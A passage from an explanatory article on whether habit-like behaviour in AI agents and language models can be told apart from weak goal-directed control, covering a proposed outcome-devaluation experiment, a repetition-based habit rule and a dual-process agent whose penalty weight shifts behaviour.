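Schulz and Scheuber propose a closer equivalent of the rat experiments. They are interested in compulsive behaviour in people, which may arise because habits are too strong or because knowledge of what each response achieves is too weak. In a study by Claire Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned to give rewarded responses as well as healthy people did, but more often kept responding after hearing that the outcomes had become worthless. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome, which fits the second explanation. Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in healthy people through long practice and failed each time, which counts somewhat against the first.

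The machine experiment would work as follows:

1. Researchers train two identical copies of an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and the other for a long time.
2. They make one outcome worthless. They either tell the agent or, in a separate phase, set the reward for that outcome to zero without saying so.
3. They test the agent without feedback, as in the rat experiments.
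4. They check whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome.
5. If they can find a part of the network that links cues directly to responses, they switch it off and repeat the test.

The two explanations predict different results for an agent that keeps responding:

| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excessive habit |
|---|---|---|
| Short and long training | keeps responding after both | keeps responding only after long training |
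| Knowledge of outcomes | impaired | intact |
| Switching off the link from cue to response | does not help | restores sensitivity to the outcome's worth |

Language models need a further control because the text they learned from includes descriptions of habits. A model might keep responding after long training because psychology texts describe this behavior. Schulz and Scheuber would give a written account of the training to a copy of the model that has not had it. If the copy behaves the same way, the description alone could explain the result. If it does not, the researchers must also show that the copy can use such a description in another task. They would also have models from other developers predict the results beforehand. Switching off part of the network is the most informative step because it leaves the model's input text unchanged.

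The general checklist includes further controls. Researchers should repeat each test and check that unrelated abilities are intact. They should also train another copy of the system on neutral material for just as long, because long training might make any behaviour harder to change.

In the silent version of step 2, the agent should encounter the worthless outcome without a chance to respond, because otherwise it could simply learn to stop responding.

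The four maze agents suggest two more tests. An outdated searcher would match neither column of the table, because it would keep responding but would also know which outcome each response produces and have no direct link from cue to response to switch off. Researchers should therefore also test whether the agent knows what the outcome is now worth. An agent that stops responding could be an informed policy, so researchers also need to swap the outcomes to find out whether it uses a model of consequences.

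Schulz and Scheuber present this experiment as a worked example of their criteria and report no results. They also reviewed 43 published studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them. Three of these studies compared rival explanations of a human condition, but they concerned disorganized speech, depression and learned helplessness, not habit. The helplessness study, from their own group, used pairs of identical small language models. Both models in a pair performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on its actions. That model later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. This suggests that an agent's history of consequences can have a lasting effect that researchers could study, although the group did not run a told copy.

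### Repetition without reward

The comparison between habits and trained policies assumes that reward builds habits. In 2019, Kevin Miller and colleagues proposed that repetition does, whether or not it pays off. A simple rule of this kind is:

new strength = old strength + 0.1 × (1 − old strength)

If an animal turns left 20 times without any reward, the habit's strength grows from 0 to 0.88. The policy-gradient rule would leave the weight h unchanged, because it multiplies each change by the reward, which is zero here. Versions of the rule that compare the reward with its recent average could weaken the tendency to turn left.

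If this theory is right, the closest equivalent of an animal's habit in AI may be imitation. A habit would not correspond to a policy trained on reward or to the cached values in the model by Daw and colleagues. A language model's initial training uses no reward, but makes the model more likely to produce whatever its training text contains. GPT-OSS's attraction to useless keys would be a habit in this sense if it does come from text about games. Reinforcement learning later strengthens some responses according to their reward. A persistent response could come from either stage, and devaluation alone would not reveal which.

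### One system or two

Habit and planning may also not be separate systems. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, trained an agent with two networks on a single objective:

average reward − λ · [ L(π₀) + L(π | π₀) ]

The network π₀ provides a default policy, which π adjusts to choose the action. L(π₀) measures the complexity of the default, and L(π | π₀) measures how far the final choice departs from it. The agent therefore does best when its default is simple and it overrides that default only when doing so is worthwhile. Both networks had the same size and inputs.

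In a navigation task with two possible goals, a cue showed the agent which one to reach, and one goal came up more often. The complete agent followed the cue, but when Moskovitz and colleagues removed π, it ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent goal. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex sometimes make the same mistake and go to a familiar place instead of the one they were asked to find.

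In the maze, changing λ, the weight of the penalty for complexity and for departing from the default, can turn one kind of behaviour into the other. Suppose the default turns left 90% of the time, and the left food is now worth 0 and the right food 6. If the default stays the same, the best probability for each turn is proportional to its default probability times e^(value/λ). With λ = 1, the agent turns right 98% of the time and passes the devaluation test. With λ = 5, it turns right only 27% of the time, although it knows what both foods are worth. An experimenter who saw only the second result might conclude that the agent had a habit and no knowledge of the outcome.

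Moskovitz and colleagues could remove one network because they had built the agent from two. An ordinary language model is not divided this way, and its habitual and goal-directed responses may depend on the same weights. If they do, researchers could not switch off the link from cue to response, which is the most informative step in Schulz and Scheuber's experiment. Schulz and Scheuber accept this limitation. The evidence would then have to come from behaviour that other models had failed to predict.
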